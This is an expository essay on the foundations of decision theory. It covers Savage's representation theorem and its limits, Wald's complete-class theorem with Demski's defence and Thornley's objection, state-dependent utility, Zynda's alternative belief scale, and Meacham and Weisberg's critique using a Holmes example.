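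"Finitely additive" means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up when there are finitely many of them, but not necessarily when there are infinitely many. "Bounded" means that utilities can't grow without limit as consequences get better. Savage hadn't noticed in 1954 that his postulates imply bounded utility, and he and Peter Fishburn discovered it later. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility for money therefore violates the postulates if there is no limit to how much someone can win. P is also unique only if we require the utility function to give a consequence the same value in every state. Without that restriction, other pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences.

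### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's agent has preferences over every function from states to consequences. Bradley lists this as an extra postulate, P0, because so much depends on it. With two states and six consequences, the omelette problem has 6² = 36 such functions, but the cook can perform only three of them. One of the others produces a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good. Six of the 36 are constant acts, which give the same consequence in both states. One of these yields a five-egg omelette and destroys one good egg, even when the sixth egg is rotten and there are only five good eggs to start with.

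The theory needs constant acts because Savage defines a preference for one consequence over another as a preference between the two constant acts. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in a letter to Savage that some of these acts make no sense. Savage replied that they work "something like construction lines in geometry", and that a person can say whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available.

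Bradley thinks this underestimates the problem, and gives the example of life insurance. Being paid while alive and being paid while dead are different consequences, so P3 requires us to write "paid, and dead" as a separate consequence. But P0 then requires a preference about being paid and dead in a state in which one is alive. The more fully we describe consequences to satisfy P3, the fewer of them can occur in every state, yet P0 requires that all of them can. This seems a serious objection to reading the theorem as a description of agents, because nothing an agent does could reveal her preferences between impossible acts, though someone who wants advice may find it useful to imagine them.

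P6 also requires infinitely many states, since it must be possible to divide them without end. A cook who considers only whether the egg is good or rotten violates P6, even if she explicitly calculates expected utilities. Adding coin tosses to the states solves this in principle, but ten tosses turn the two states into 2,048, and the number of functions from these to the six consequences has 1,594 digits.

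### Why no record of choices is enough

Suppose an observer records every choice the cook makes in fifty years, and all of them fit the postulates. The record is finite, but the postulates concern infinitely many acts, so her next choice could still violate P1 or P2. A record can, however, show that she has violated a postulate. For example, if she takes Rome over Oslo when the alternative prize is $500, and Oslo over Rome when the alternative is nothing, she has violated P2, provided that neither choice was a toss-up and her tastes didn't change in between. But no record can show a violation of P6, which requires that some fine enough division of the states exist. An observer who has tried a thousand divisions without success can't rule out that a finer one would work. Only P5 is easy to confirm, because one strict preference between consequences is enough.

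Single preferences are hard to observe too. An agent who picks f over g may be indifferent and have picked at random. Savage suggests adding a tiny bonus to g and seeing whether she switches, but he concedes that this assumes we already know what counts as a tiny bonus for her. He also describes a man on a hot day who likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once the man has chosen the swim, we can't find out how he ranks the other two, because the choice is now between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them honestly, but only if his preferences don't depend on the draw, which is close to assuming part of the theory we wanted to test.

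Bradley raises a deeper difficulty. Savage defines an act as a function from states to consequences, but an observer who watches the cook reach for the saucer can't see what she believes would happen in each state. We could ask her, but then we could also ask what she prefers instead of inferring it from her choices.

### What Savage wanted the theory for

None of this would have troubled Savage much, since he wasn't mainly trying to predict anyone's behaviour. He allowed that one can read the postulates as a "crude and shallow" theory of how people decide, useful within limits, but wrote that it makes many predictions that are easily seen to be false. Redescribing what people want can often rescue the theory, but Savage thought there was no firm rule for when this turns it into a tautology.

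Savage wanted the postulates mainly to "police my own decisions for consistency" and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. He compared them to logic, which describes human thinking poorly but is useful for catching mistakes. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he never had trouble reversing one of the three preferences. He had no argument to refute someone who felt no such discomfort.

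Like logic, the theory gives no method for repairing an inconsistency. Suppose someone thinks that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, and also that getting at least four heads is more likely than getting heads on both of the first two tosses. Six sequences have at least four heads and eight begin with two heads, so she has to give up one of these beliefs. Most of us would keep the equal chances, but the postulates don't require that. Savage was also bothered that, according to the theory, he could determine his probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, when he obviously couldn't.

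### Small worlds

Taken literally, the theory requires each person to make a single decision in her life, a choice between complete plans that cover every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", since people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. We have to apply the theory to a small world instead, a simplified problem with a few broad states and consequences. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

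The difficulty is that consequences in a small world aren't really final. Jones, for example, is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. Each of these apparently certain consequences is really an act whose results are uncertain. How much he'll enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he'll regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill.

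This can distort the probabilities without breaking any postulate. Suppose that Jones can win a sun hat, a bicycle or a convertible, that each is worth three times as much to him in a hot summer as in a cool one, and that he thinks hot and cool equally likely. He would rather bet on a hot summer, whichever prize is offered. An observer who treats each prize as a single fixed consequence sees nothing wrong, because Jones ranks the prizes in the same order whatever the weather and bets on the same events for all of them. But she infers from his bets that he gives a hot summer a probability of 3/4, because three quarters of a prize's expected value to him comes from hot summers.

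Savage found the general formula behind cases like this. He showed, to his own surprise, that the utilities are correct even when the probabilities are not. He thought the risk of being misled was remote, but he had no practical test for it and called this "ground for caution". His confidence seems justified for lotteries, since the winning number doesn't affect what a car is worth, but less so for weather, illness or elections, which change the value of many things at once.

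### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a much simpler theorem that allows two kinds of uncertainty. An act in their version gives the agent a lottery with known probabilities in each state, like a ticket on a horse race whose prizes are spins of a roulette wheel. Such acts can be mixed state by state, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms carry over almost unchanged, as the list in the HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* shows. Two further conditions resemble P5 and P3: the agent isn't indifferent between everything, and she prefers an act if she prefers the lottery it gives in every state. A handful of states is enough, because the wheel provides the arbitrarily small probabilities for which Savage needed endless coin tosses. If the cook is indifferent between winning a prize when the egg is good and winning it with an 80% chance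 on the wheel, her probability that the egg is good is 0.8. The theorem takes the wheel's probabilities for granted, and Gilboa counts this as a drawback because the idea of objective probability is controversial.

### What the theorem leaves free

Savage's theorem doesn't determine which probabilities or utilities an agent has. An agent who maximises expected utility satisfies all seven postulates whenever the probability is finitely additive and lets us divide every event in any proportion, and the utility function is bounded and not constant. In the omelette example, suppose a six-egg omelette has a utility of 10, a five-egg omelette 8, a five-egg omelette with a good egg wasted 7, and no omelette 0. Washing a saucer takes off 1 point for most cooks, and 3 for one who hates it.

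| Probability that the egg is good | Cost of washing a saucer | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 7.05 | Bowl |
| 0.8 | 1 | 8 | 8.6 | 7.2 | Saucer |
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 | Bowl |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.8 | Throw away |

All four cooks can satisfy the postulates. If they are offered a dollar for correctly guessing whether the egg is good or rotten, the last cook bets that it is rotten and the other three bet that it is good. A cook who is almost certain that the egg contains a dragon can also satisfy the postulates, as long as her bets match that belief.

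Savage accepted this. He thought that two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different opinions, and he doubted that anyone would find further principles strong enough to make them agree. Shared evidence often reduces disagreement. If two people watch the same long series of coin tosses, their opinions about the coin will almost certainly end up close together, unless one of them started with an extreme view, such as giving some possibilities no chance at all. But Savage thought that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, however long, there are typically pairs of non-extreme opinions that it can't be expected to bring close together.

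## The complete-class theorem: decision rules that are not dominated

Savage's agent has a probability for every event, but Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, started with people who have no such probabilities. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950) says that in many statistical problems we can't assume there is a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the states before any data come in. Where there is one, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. Wald wanted to compare methods of deciding without using a prior, but his results turned out to involve priors.

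### Rules, losses and risks

One of Wald's examples is the inspection of a batch of manufactured goods when checking every unit would cost too much. In a small version, a batch is either good, with 10% of its units defective, or bad, with 40% defective. An inspector tests one unit at random and then accepts or rejects the batch. She loses 1 if she accepts a bad batch or rejects a good one, and nothing otherwise. A decision rule assigns an action to everything she might observe, so she has four to choose from:

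| Decision rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 1 |
| Always reject | 1 | 0 |
| Accept if the unit works | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Accept if the unit is defective | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The risk of a rule in a given state is its average loss there, taken over the data that the state might produce. For state θ and rule δ,

R(θ, δ) = Σ f(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)),

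where f(x | θ) is the probability of observing x in that state, δ(x) is the action the rule then prescribes, and L is the loss. The third rule, for example, goes wrong on a good batch only if the tested unit happens to be defective, which has probability 0.1.

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. In another of Wald's examples, an experimenter takes nine measurements with normally distributed errors and has to decide whether the true value is below zero. Deciding by the average of the measurements dominates deciding by their median. If the true value is 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the decision is wrong about 7% of the time using the average and about 11% using the median.

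The inspector's fourth rule looks foolish, but none of the other three dominates it. A rule that uses a coin toss does. If she rejects the batch on heads, and on tails accepts it only if the unit works, her risk is 0.55 for a good batch and 0.3 for a bad one, both lower than under the fourth rule. Wald's theory therefore counts randomised rules among the available ones.

A Bayes rule for a given prior is a rule whose risk, averaged over the states using that prior, is as low as possible. (This is different from Bayes' rule for updating probabilities.) A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. The class of all rules is trivially complete, so the interesting complete classes are small ones. Wald showed that if there is a smallest complete class, it consists of exactly the admissible rules.

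### The theorem for finitely many states

Suppose there are finitely many states, possible observations and actions, and that the agent may randomise. Then:

- every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and
- every Bayes rule for a prior that gives each state a positive probability is admissible.

The second half requires a prior that gives every state a positive probability. Someone who is certain that a batch is good doesn't care how a rule performs on bad batches, so a rule can be Bayes for her prior and still be dominated. In the finite case, we can also strengthen the first half, because every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, therefore states the theorem as a single "if and only if".

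The inspector's fourth rule illustrates what the theorem excludes. Let g be her prior probability that the batch is good. Accepting after a defective unit makes sense only if the batch is still more likely good than bad, which requires g to be at least 0.8. Rejecting after a working unit requires g to be at most 0.4. Each action is sensible under some priors, but no prior supports both. Under an admissible rule, the actions taken after different observations must all fit a single prior, updated on what was observed.

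### Four options and two states

The theorem is easier to picture when there are no data and each rule is just an option. The table below lists four options, with payoffs instead of losses, so higher is better. The last three columns give the expected payoff for three values of p, the probability of state 1.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 |
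| b | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| c | 1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| d | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

No single option dominates c. Options a and d give less than c in state 2, and b gives less in state 1. But an agent who tosses a fair coin between b and d gets 1.5 points on average in state 1 and 3 in state 2, which is half a point more than c gives in each state.

This also means that c is not the best option for any prior. The coin toss between b and d beats c by half a point whatever p is, and the better of b and d is always at least as good as the coin toss. The expected payoffs are 4p for a, 4 − 4p for b and 2 + p for d. So b is best up to p = 0.4, d from there to p = 2/3, and a above that, with ties at the two boundaries.

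The theorem rules out c but gives no basis for choosing among a, b and d. It also doesn't imply that someone who has picked c should switch to just any admissible option. Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. For instance, moving from c to a makes the outcome 2.5 worse if state 2 obtains.

Even c is dominated only relative to the states we list. If we add a third state in which c yields 5 and the other options yield nothing, c becomes admissible, because any mixture that includes another option does worse in that state. If we add enough strange states, hardly any behaviour is dominated.

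### A line between the attainable and the better

A graph shows why the theorem holds. Each option is a point, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. The mixtures of two options are the points on the straight line between them. The attainable points fill a four-sided figure with corners at a, d, b and c, whose upper right edge runs from b through d to a.

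Any point that dominated an admissible point d would lie above it, to its right, or both. Those points fill a quadrant with its corner at d, and none of them is attainable. The figure and the quadrant are both convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of either region stays inside that region. We can always draw a straight line between two convex regions that don't overlap, and here it has to pass through d.

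The line has an equation w₁x + w₂y = k, where the left side is at most k in the figure and at least k in the quadrant. Neither weight can be negative. If w₁ were, we could go far enough right within the quadrant to bring the sum below k. We can therefore divide both weights by their total to get two probabilities, which form the prior. No attainable point has a higher average than d under this prior, so d is Bayes.

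The edge from b to d lies on the line 2x + 3y = 12, which gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The edge from d to a lies on 2x + y = 8, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. At the corner d, the line can pivot between these two positions, so a range of priors fits the choice of d. With three states the line becomes a plane, and the argument works for any finite number of states.

Sometimes the only line that fits is horizontal or vertical, and then one state gets probability zero. We can always avoid this by tilting the line slightly if the figure has finitely many corners, but not always if its edge is curved. A reader of Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), an essay defending the theorem as a foundation for decision theory, gave an example, and Demski conceded the point. Someone forecasts the probability q that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it doesn't. Always forecasting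 0 is admissible, because every other forecast does worse when the coin lands tails. But the best forecast under any prior is the prior probability of heads, so 0 is best only for someone who gives heads probability zero.

Game theorists use a closely related result, which *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls the Wald–Pearce lemma. According to the lemma, an action is not a best response to any belief if and only if some mixed strategy does strictly better in every state. Wald saw the connection with games from the start, and treated the decision problem as a two-player game of the kind von Neumann studied, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

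### Infinitely many states

An early version of the theorem, in Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), already went beyond finite problems. Under certain conditions, for any rule that isn't Bayes, some Bayes rule has a risk at least as low in every state. Ordinary statistical problems often break the conditions in the early papers. One condition was that the set of states be compact, which for a quantity measured on a line means roughly that its possible values have upper and lower limits and include them. Wald (1949) noted, in an article also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, that even a normal distribution breaks this condition when its mean is unknown and could be any number.

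In that problem, suppose the loss is squared error and we have a single measurement x with an error variance of 1. Estimating the mean as x is admissible, but it isn't Bayes for any prior. A normal prior centred on zero with variance K gives the estimate Kx/(K + 1), which is closer to zero than x is. If x is 10, the estimate is 5 for K = 1 and about 9.9 for K = 100. The estimate approaches x as the prior gets wider but never reaches it, so the rule of estimating the mean as x is a limit of these Bayes rules.

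Alternatively, we can give equal weight to all intervals of the same length on the line. This prior is improper because its total weight is infinite rather than 1. If we apply the usual formulas anyway, they give exactly x.

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, review a long series of attempts to restore the link between admissible rules and Bayes rules. Under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules, and under stricter conditions it is Bayes for a possibly improper prior. But a limit of Bayes rules can be inadmissible. Charles Stein showed that this happens when three or more unknown means are each estimated by their own measurement. Rougier remarks that this result might be called "Stein's bombshell", and that the standard method still prevails in applied statistics.

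Some decision problems have no admissible rule. If an agent must name a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and loses that amount, it would always lose less by naming half as much, so every choice is dominated.

A more recent result, from Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser's *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), needs none of the old conditions. It allows priors that give some states an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than any positive real number. If the available rules include all their mixtures, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes, among the ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. The result is elegant, but such a prior is far from anything we could measure by offering an agent bets.

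### What goes in and what comes out

The three theorems start from different things:

| Theorem | What it takes as given | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries, with probabilities | Utilities |
| Savage | Preferences between all acts | Probabilities and utilities |
| Complete class | A payoff for every action in every state, the probabilities of the data in each state, and averaging over chance within a state | A prior over the states |

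In the last row, the coin toss beats c only on average. When the coin picks b and state 1 obtains, the agent gets nothing, whereas c would have given it 1. Calling c dominated therefore assumes that the agent judges options by their averages.

That is fine if the payoffs are already von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but it may not be if they are dollars. Suppose someone's utilities for $0, $1, $2, $2.50, $3 and $4 are 0, 6, 8, 9, 9.5 and 10. At p = 0.2 her expected utility is 8.4 for c, 8.3 for d, 8 for b and 2 for a. Option c is now the best, and the theorem does not rule it out.

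Wald's conclusion is also narrower, because it covers a single choice from a fixed set of rules, while the other two theorems cover an agent's preferences between all options at once. Suppose an agent faces our four options twice, the unknown state is the same both times, and the payoffs add up. She takes b the first time and a the second. Each choice is admissible, although b is best only if p is at most 0.4 and a only if p is at least 2/3. Together they pay (4, 4), and taking d twice would have paid (6, 4). The pair is therefore dominated, but we see this only if we treat the two choices as one decision. As with Savage's small worlds, whoever applies the theorem has to decide how much of the agent's life to include in the problem.

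### Demski's defence and Thornley's objection

Arguments that an incoherent agent would lose money usually involve someone offering it a clever series of bets or trades. Demski thinks this is a serious flaw. Belief isn't the same as willingness to bet, and an agent that never meets such a person seems to have no practical reason to arrange its choices around one. A properly consequentialist argument would show that the agent loses something in the decision it actually faces.

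Demski argues that the complete-class theorem lets us convince someone by helping her, without anyone having to exploit her. If she chooses c, we can show her a rule that would have given her more on average in each state. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is a real advantage over the story of the fruit trader who ends up a penny poorer.

Demski also admits that a foundation for probability shouldn't begin by assuming probabilities, and proposes ways to remove them. The probabilities of the data are the easy ones to remove, because we can include measurement errors in the description of the state. "Zero degrees, and the thermometer reads one" is then a separate state, and each state determines what the agent observes.

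The coin tosses and the payoff scale are harder. Demski suggests using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state to get the payoffs, and then weakening its axioms by moving the coin tosses into the states too. But once the coin tosses are part of the states, the coin toss between b and d no longer dominates c, because it has a lower payoff in the state where the coin toss gives b and state 1 obtains. Averaging over the coin then needs another justification, for which Demski's sketch uses a further theorem, by Marcus Pivato, about preferences that treat different states separately.

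The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorem still assumes the agent's preferences over what happens in each state are complete and transitive. As in the fruit example, an agent who can't rank two of the possible results has no payoff scale, so we can't plot the numbers the proof starts from.

This matters for coherence arguments, which hold that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility will accept dominated results, and that capable agents will therefore be representable that way. Thornley argues that no theorem establishes this. He grants that Wald's theorem, unlike the other two, at least involves domination, but objects that it applies only to complete preferences and so can't show that incomplete ones lead to dominated choices. The objection seems correct, and Demski's repairs don't meet it, since they drop independence and continuity but keep a full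 ranking within each state.

### Priors that nobody holds

An agent whose choice is Bayes for some prior need not believe that prior, or anything else about the states. Wald's minimax rule, for example, picks whatever makes the worst case as good as possible, and Wald thought it reasonable when no prior is known. Among our options, an agent following this rule takes d with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, which guarantees an average of 2.4 in either state. That mixture is Bayes only for p = 0.4, which Wald called the least favourable prior, meaning the one under which the best attainable average is lowest. The agent chose the mixture by considering worst cases, and would have chosen it even if a reliable forecast had put the probability of state 1 at 0.9.

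Demski points out that the proof doesn't depend on the states being states of the world. "State 1" and "state 2" could be two people, with the payoffs being what each person gets. An option is then admissible if no available alternative makes one person better off without making the other worse off, and the same line gives each person a weight. Under this reading, the weights 0.4 and 0.6 are clearly not probabilities. One reader commented that two people might reach such an outcome by bargaining, so that the weights rationalise the outcome but didn't produce it, and that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed.

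The theorem also gives no grounds for criticising an agent that ignores the beliefs it has. Someone who is 90% sure of state 1 expects 3.6 from a and 0.4 from b. If she takes b anyway, her choice is admissible, because no other option yields as much in state 2.

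## One set of preferences, several descriptions of the mind

If someone's preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, his proof turns them into a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. Other numbers fit the same preferences equally well, and some of them describe a person with quite different beliefs, so we can't assume that the numbers from the proof are her actual beliefs and desires.

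### Half or two thirds

An agent can win prizes that depend on whether tomorrow is rainy or sunny. In one description, she thinks the two are equally likely, and a theatre ticket has a utility of 8, a book 4 and nothing 0, whatever the weather. In another, she gives rain a probability of 2/3 and sun 1/3, but every prize has three quarters of its original utility in the rain and one and a half times that utility in the sun. The ticket then has a utility of 6 on a rainy day and 12 on a sunny one.

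| Act | Rain 1/2, sun 1/2 | Rain 2/3, sun 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket if rain, nothing if sun | 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 0 = 4 | 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4 |
| Nothing if rain, ticket if sun | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 8 = 4 | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 12 = 4 |
| Book if rain, ticket if sun | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 8 = 6 | 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 12 = 6 |

The totals match for every possible act, because 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 both equal 1/2. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the general method: if we replace the original probabilities p with any others, q, that give every state a positive probability, and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s), no act's expected utility changes, because q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x) = p(s)u(x). We could even describe her as 99% sure of rain if we also say that prizes matter to her 99 times as much in the sun as in the rain.

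Savage's postulates allow all these descriptions. P3 requires her to rank the prizes in the same order in every state, and multiplying utilities by a positive number doesn't change that order. P4 requires her to bet on the same event whatever the prize, and she does, because the multiplier is the same for every prize. The postulates exclude only cruder kinds of dependence on the state, such as preferring ice cream to soup in the sun and soup to ice cream in the rain. So Savage's probabilities are unique only among descriptions in which a prize has the same utility in every state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this restriction a convention that the axioms don't imply.

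An example that Baccelli adapts from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane shows that the convention affects which probabilities an observer infers. Suppose that a crown will be worth one mark if tomorrow is sunny and two marks if it rains, and that our agent values money in proportion to the amount. She is indifferent between winning 10 marks if it rains and 10 marks if it's sunny, so an observer who records prizes in marks infers that she thinks rain and sun equally likely. But 10 crowns are worth 20 marks in the rain and only 10 in the sun, so she would much rather bet on rain when the prize is in crowns. An observer who records prizes in crowns therefore infers that she gives rain a probability of 2/3. Both observers assume that a prize has the same value in every state, and neither sees her violate a postulate.

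Ramsey tried to avoid the problem by starting from an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Baccelli replies that this assumes the answer, because we need to know that the event leaves the value of every prize unchanged, and we can't learn that from her choices.

### A forecast of 60%

We can use either description to predict how she would choose between such bets today, but the two give different predictions once her beliefs change. Suppose she hears and believes a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, and we offer her the ticket as a prize for guessing the weather.

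If the ticket is worth 8 to her in any weather, betting on rain has an expected utility of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and betting on sun 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so she bets on rain. If it is worth 6 in the rain and 12 in the sun, betting on rain has an expected utility of 3.6 and betting on sun 4.8, so she bets on sun. Her earlier preferences are consistent with both predictions. We could tell which prediction is right if we already knew how she would bet after each possible forecast, but then we wouldn't need a description of her mind to predict the bet.

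We could also ask her how likely she thinks rain is, but economists who accept only choices as evidence can't use her answer. In 1961 Jacques Drèze found a way to infer her probabilities from her choices, which works if she can influence which state comes about. Suppose our agent thinks rain and sun equally likely and owns a machine, free to run, that raises the chance of rain to 70%. She switches it on whenever she has more to gain from rain, so she evaluates acts with the machine using probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and all others using 0.5 and 0.5. If we instead describe her as multiplying the value of prizes by 3/4 in the rain and 3/2 in the sun, we have to divide her probabilities by the same numbers. For acts without the machine this gives 2/3 and 1/3, as before. For acts with the machine it gives about 0.93 and 0.2, which add up to 1.13 and so can't be probabilities. No other pair of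 unequal multipliers works for both kinds of act. Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that a prize's utility doesn't also depend on which act produced it.

The proof relies on the agent using different probabilities for different acts, which she can do without influencing the states. A cautious person, for example, might have several probabilities for rain in mind and judge each act by the one that makes it look worst. Under the right conditions, her choices determine the whole set of probabilities. But she violates Savage's postulates, so, oddly, choices can reveal more about the beliefs of someone who violates the theory than of someone who follows it. Even then, as Baccelli concedes, a wide range of probabilities may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs about rain.

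### Zynda's belief scale

The philosopher Lyle Zynda found another way to redescribe the same agent, using degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, presents the example by replacing each probability p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, so impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. If the agent is certain that either rain or sun will happen, but not both, and thinks them equally likely, each gets 5.5 and "rain or sun" gets 10. The laws of probability would require "rain or sun" to get 11, because the probabilities of events that exclude each other have to add up.

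We also change the rule for evaluating acts. For each outcome, we multiply the utility by the degree of belief and subtract the utility, then add up the results. The ticket if it rains scores 5.5 × 8 − 8 = 36. The book if it rains and the ticket if it's sunny score (5.5 × 4 − 4) + (5.5 × 8 − 8) = 54. These are nine times the expected utilities of 4 and 6, and the same holds for every act, since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu. So we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility with ordinary probabilities, or as maximising Zynda's quantity with degrees of belief that break the probability laws. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, concludes that such preferences don't show that someone's degrees of belief are probabilities unless we assume the expected-utility rule.

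*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that only the notation has changed, by comparing belief with length. We could replace every length of m metres with the number 10ᵐ. To get the length of two rods laid end to end, we would then multiply their numbers instead of adding them, but the rods would be the same. Zynda's scale works in the same way, because each new number depends only on the old one and the new rule undoes the change. The state-dependent description can't be a change of scale, because it turns the ticket's 8 into 6 on one kind of day and 12 on another.

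This seems right, and we can check it using the forecast of a 60% chance of rain. Zynda's degrees of belief are then 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for sun. Betting the ticket on rain scores 43.2 and betting it on sun scores 28.8, so the agent bets on rain. She does the same with ordinary probabilities and a ticket worth 8 in any weather. Only under the state-dependent description would we predict that she bets on sun.

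Zynda went further and suggested that the only real features of someone's beliefs are those on which all the fitting scales agree. The scales agree on which of two events she thinks likelier, but not on how much likelier. Meacham and Weisberg find this too little to explain what people do. Most people could easily choose whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because the second pair is so much closer in likelihood. The draft also rejects Zynda's test. When we lay rods end to end, their lengths add on the ordinary scale but not on the multiplying one, yet two one-metre rods reach as far as a two-metre rod whichever scale we use.

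### Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems can't explain what degrees of belief and utilities are or justify the rules of rational belief and choice, the two purposes for which philosophers have used them.

In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain course of action will put Irene Adler in danger, which he would like, yet he still prefers and takes the course that keeps her safe. The theorem still yields the old Holmes's probabilities and utilities, because it uses only his preferences.

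We therefore need a further assumption to draw conclusions about Holmes's mind from the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg think this assumption has to be either an empirical claim or a definition, and that it fails as either.

The claim that expected utility describes actual people conflicts with experiments in which people reliably break the axioms, and with everyday experience. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk, so fear can keep people from acting on what they believe. Psychologists also have rival theories, at the same level of abstraction, that predict choices better, which counts against even the weaker claim that expected utility describes people approximately. We have no evidence for the claim restricted to people who satisfy all the axioms, since we have never met any. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to saying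 that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. Perhaps they wouldn't, but they might equally have the same desires as the rest of us and the willpower to resist them.

If we instead define beliefs and utilities as whatever the theorem yields, the claim can't be false, but it becomes uninteresting. People who break the axioms then have no beliefs or utilities at all, and there is no point in telling people who obey the axioms to maximise expected utility because, as Dreier noted, they already do.

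The same gap affects the use of the theorems to justify rules. Suppose that drinking a glass of whisky has the highest expected utility given a man's actual beliefs and desires, but he pours it down the sink. He still satisfies every axiom if his preferences as a whole match those of some puritan. We can conclude from the axioms at most that he ought to choose as if he were maximising some expected utility. We don't need the theorem for that, because choosing this way is just obeying the axioms, and the argument assumed from the start that he ought to obey them.

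David Christensen tried to close the gap by adding a norm that if you think one event is more likely than another, you ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this doesn't give us probabilities, because any scale that puts events in the same order satisfies the norm. One such scale replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which gives an even chance 0 and an impossible event −1.

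Meacham and Weisberg's objection to the normative argument is hard to answer. It also means that the fitted numbers give us no independent reason to predict any particular choice after the 60% forecast. We would have to find out how this woman forms her beliefs, and how her beliefs, habits and fears together lead her to choose. Meacham and Weisberg would leave these questions to psychology.

### The case for inferring beliefs from preferences

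Many philosophers would deny that the Holmes story makes sense. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, uses "preference functionalism" for the view that preferences largely or entirely determine what someone's degrees of belief are. He counts Ramsey, Savage, Patrick Maher and Donald Davidson among its supporters. They can still accept that beliefs are real, and say that a brain state is a belief because of what it leads a person to do, much as a thing is a mousetrap because it catches mice.

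A functionalist can ask what makes it true that Holmes now has Moriarty's beliefs. Holmes would accept every bet that he would have accepted before, and he goes to the same lengths to protect Adler. If someone points to a pattern in his brain that matches one in Moriarty's, the functionalist can reply that the pattern leads to plots against Adler in Moriarty but not in Holmes, so it isn't the same belief. Meacham and Weisberg foresee this reply and point out that it relies on the kind of further assumption they were asking for. They are right, since the assumption comes from the philosophy of mind and no representation theorem proves it, but it seems reasonable if we have no better account of what a belief is.

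Functionalists can also give up the normative argument and use a representation theorem only to measure belief and desire. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticizes decision theorists for seldom distinguishing between justifying claims about rational belief and desire and measuring how strongly someone believes or desires something. A theorem used only for measurement needn't show that anyone ought to obey the axioms.

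But functionalists can't rely on preferences alone, because our agent's preferences fit both a probability of 1/2 for rain and one of 2/3. They could say there is no fact about which she believes. It seems better to look for the description that makes the most sense of her as a whole, including the evidence she has seen. If she usually trusts forecasts and the last one gave rain a 50% chance, the description with 2/3 has her ignoring it for no reason. The description with 1/2 is then better, and we should expect her to bet on rain after a forecast of 60%.

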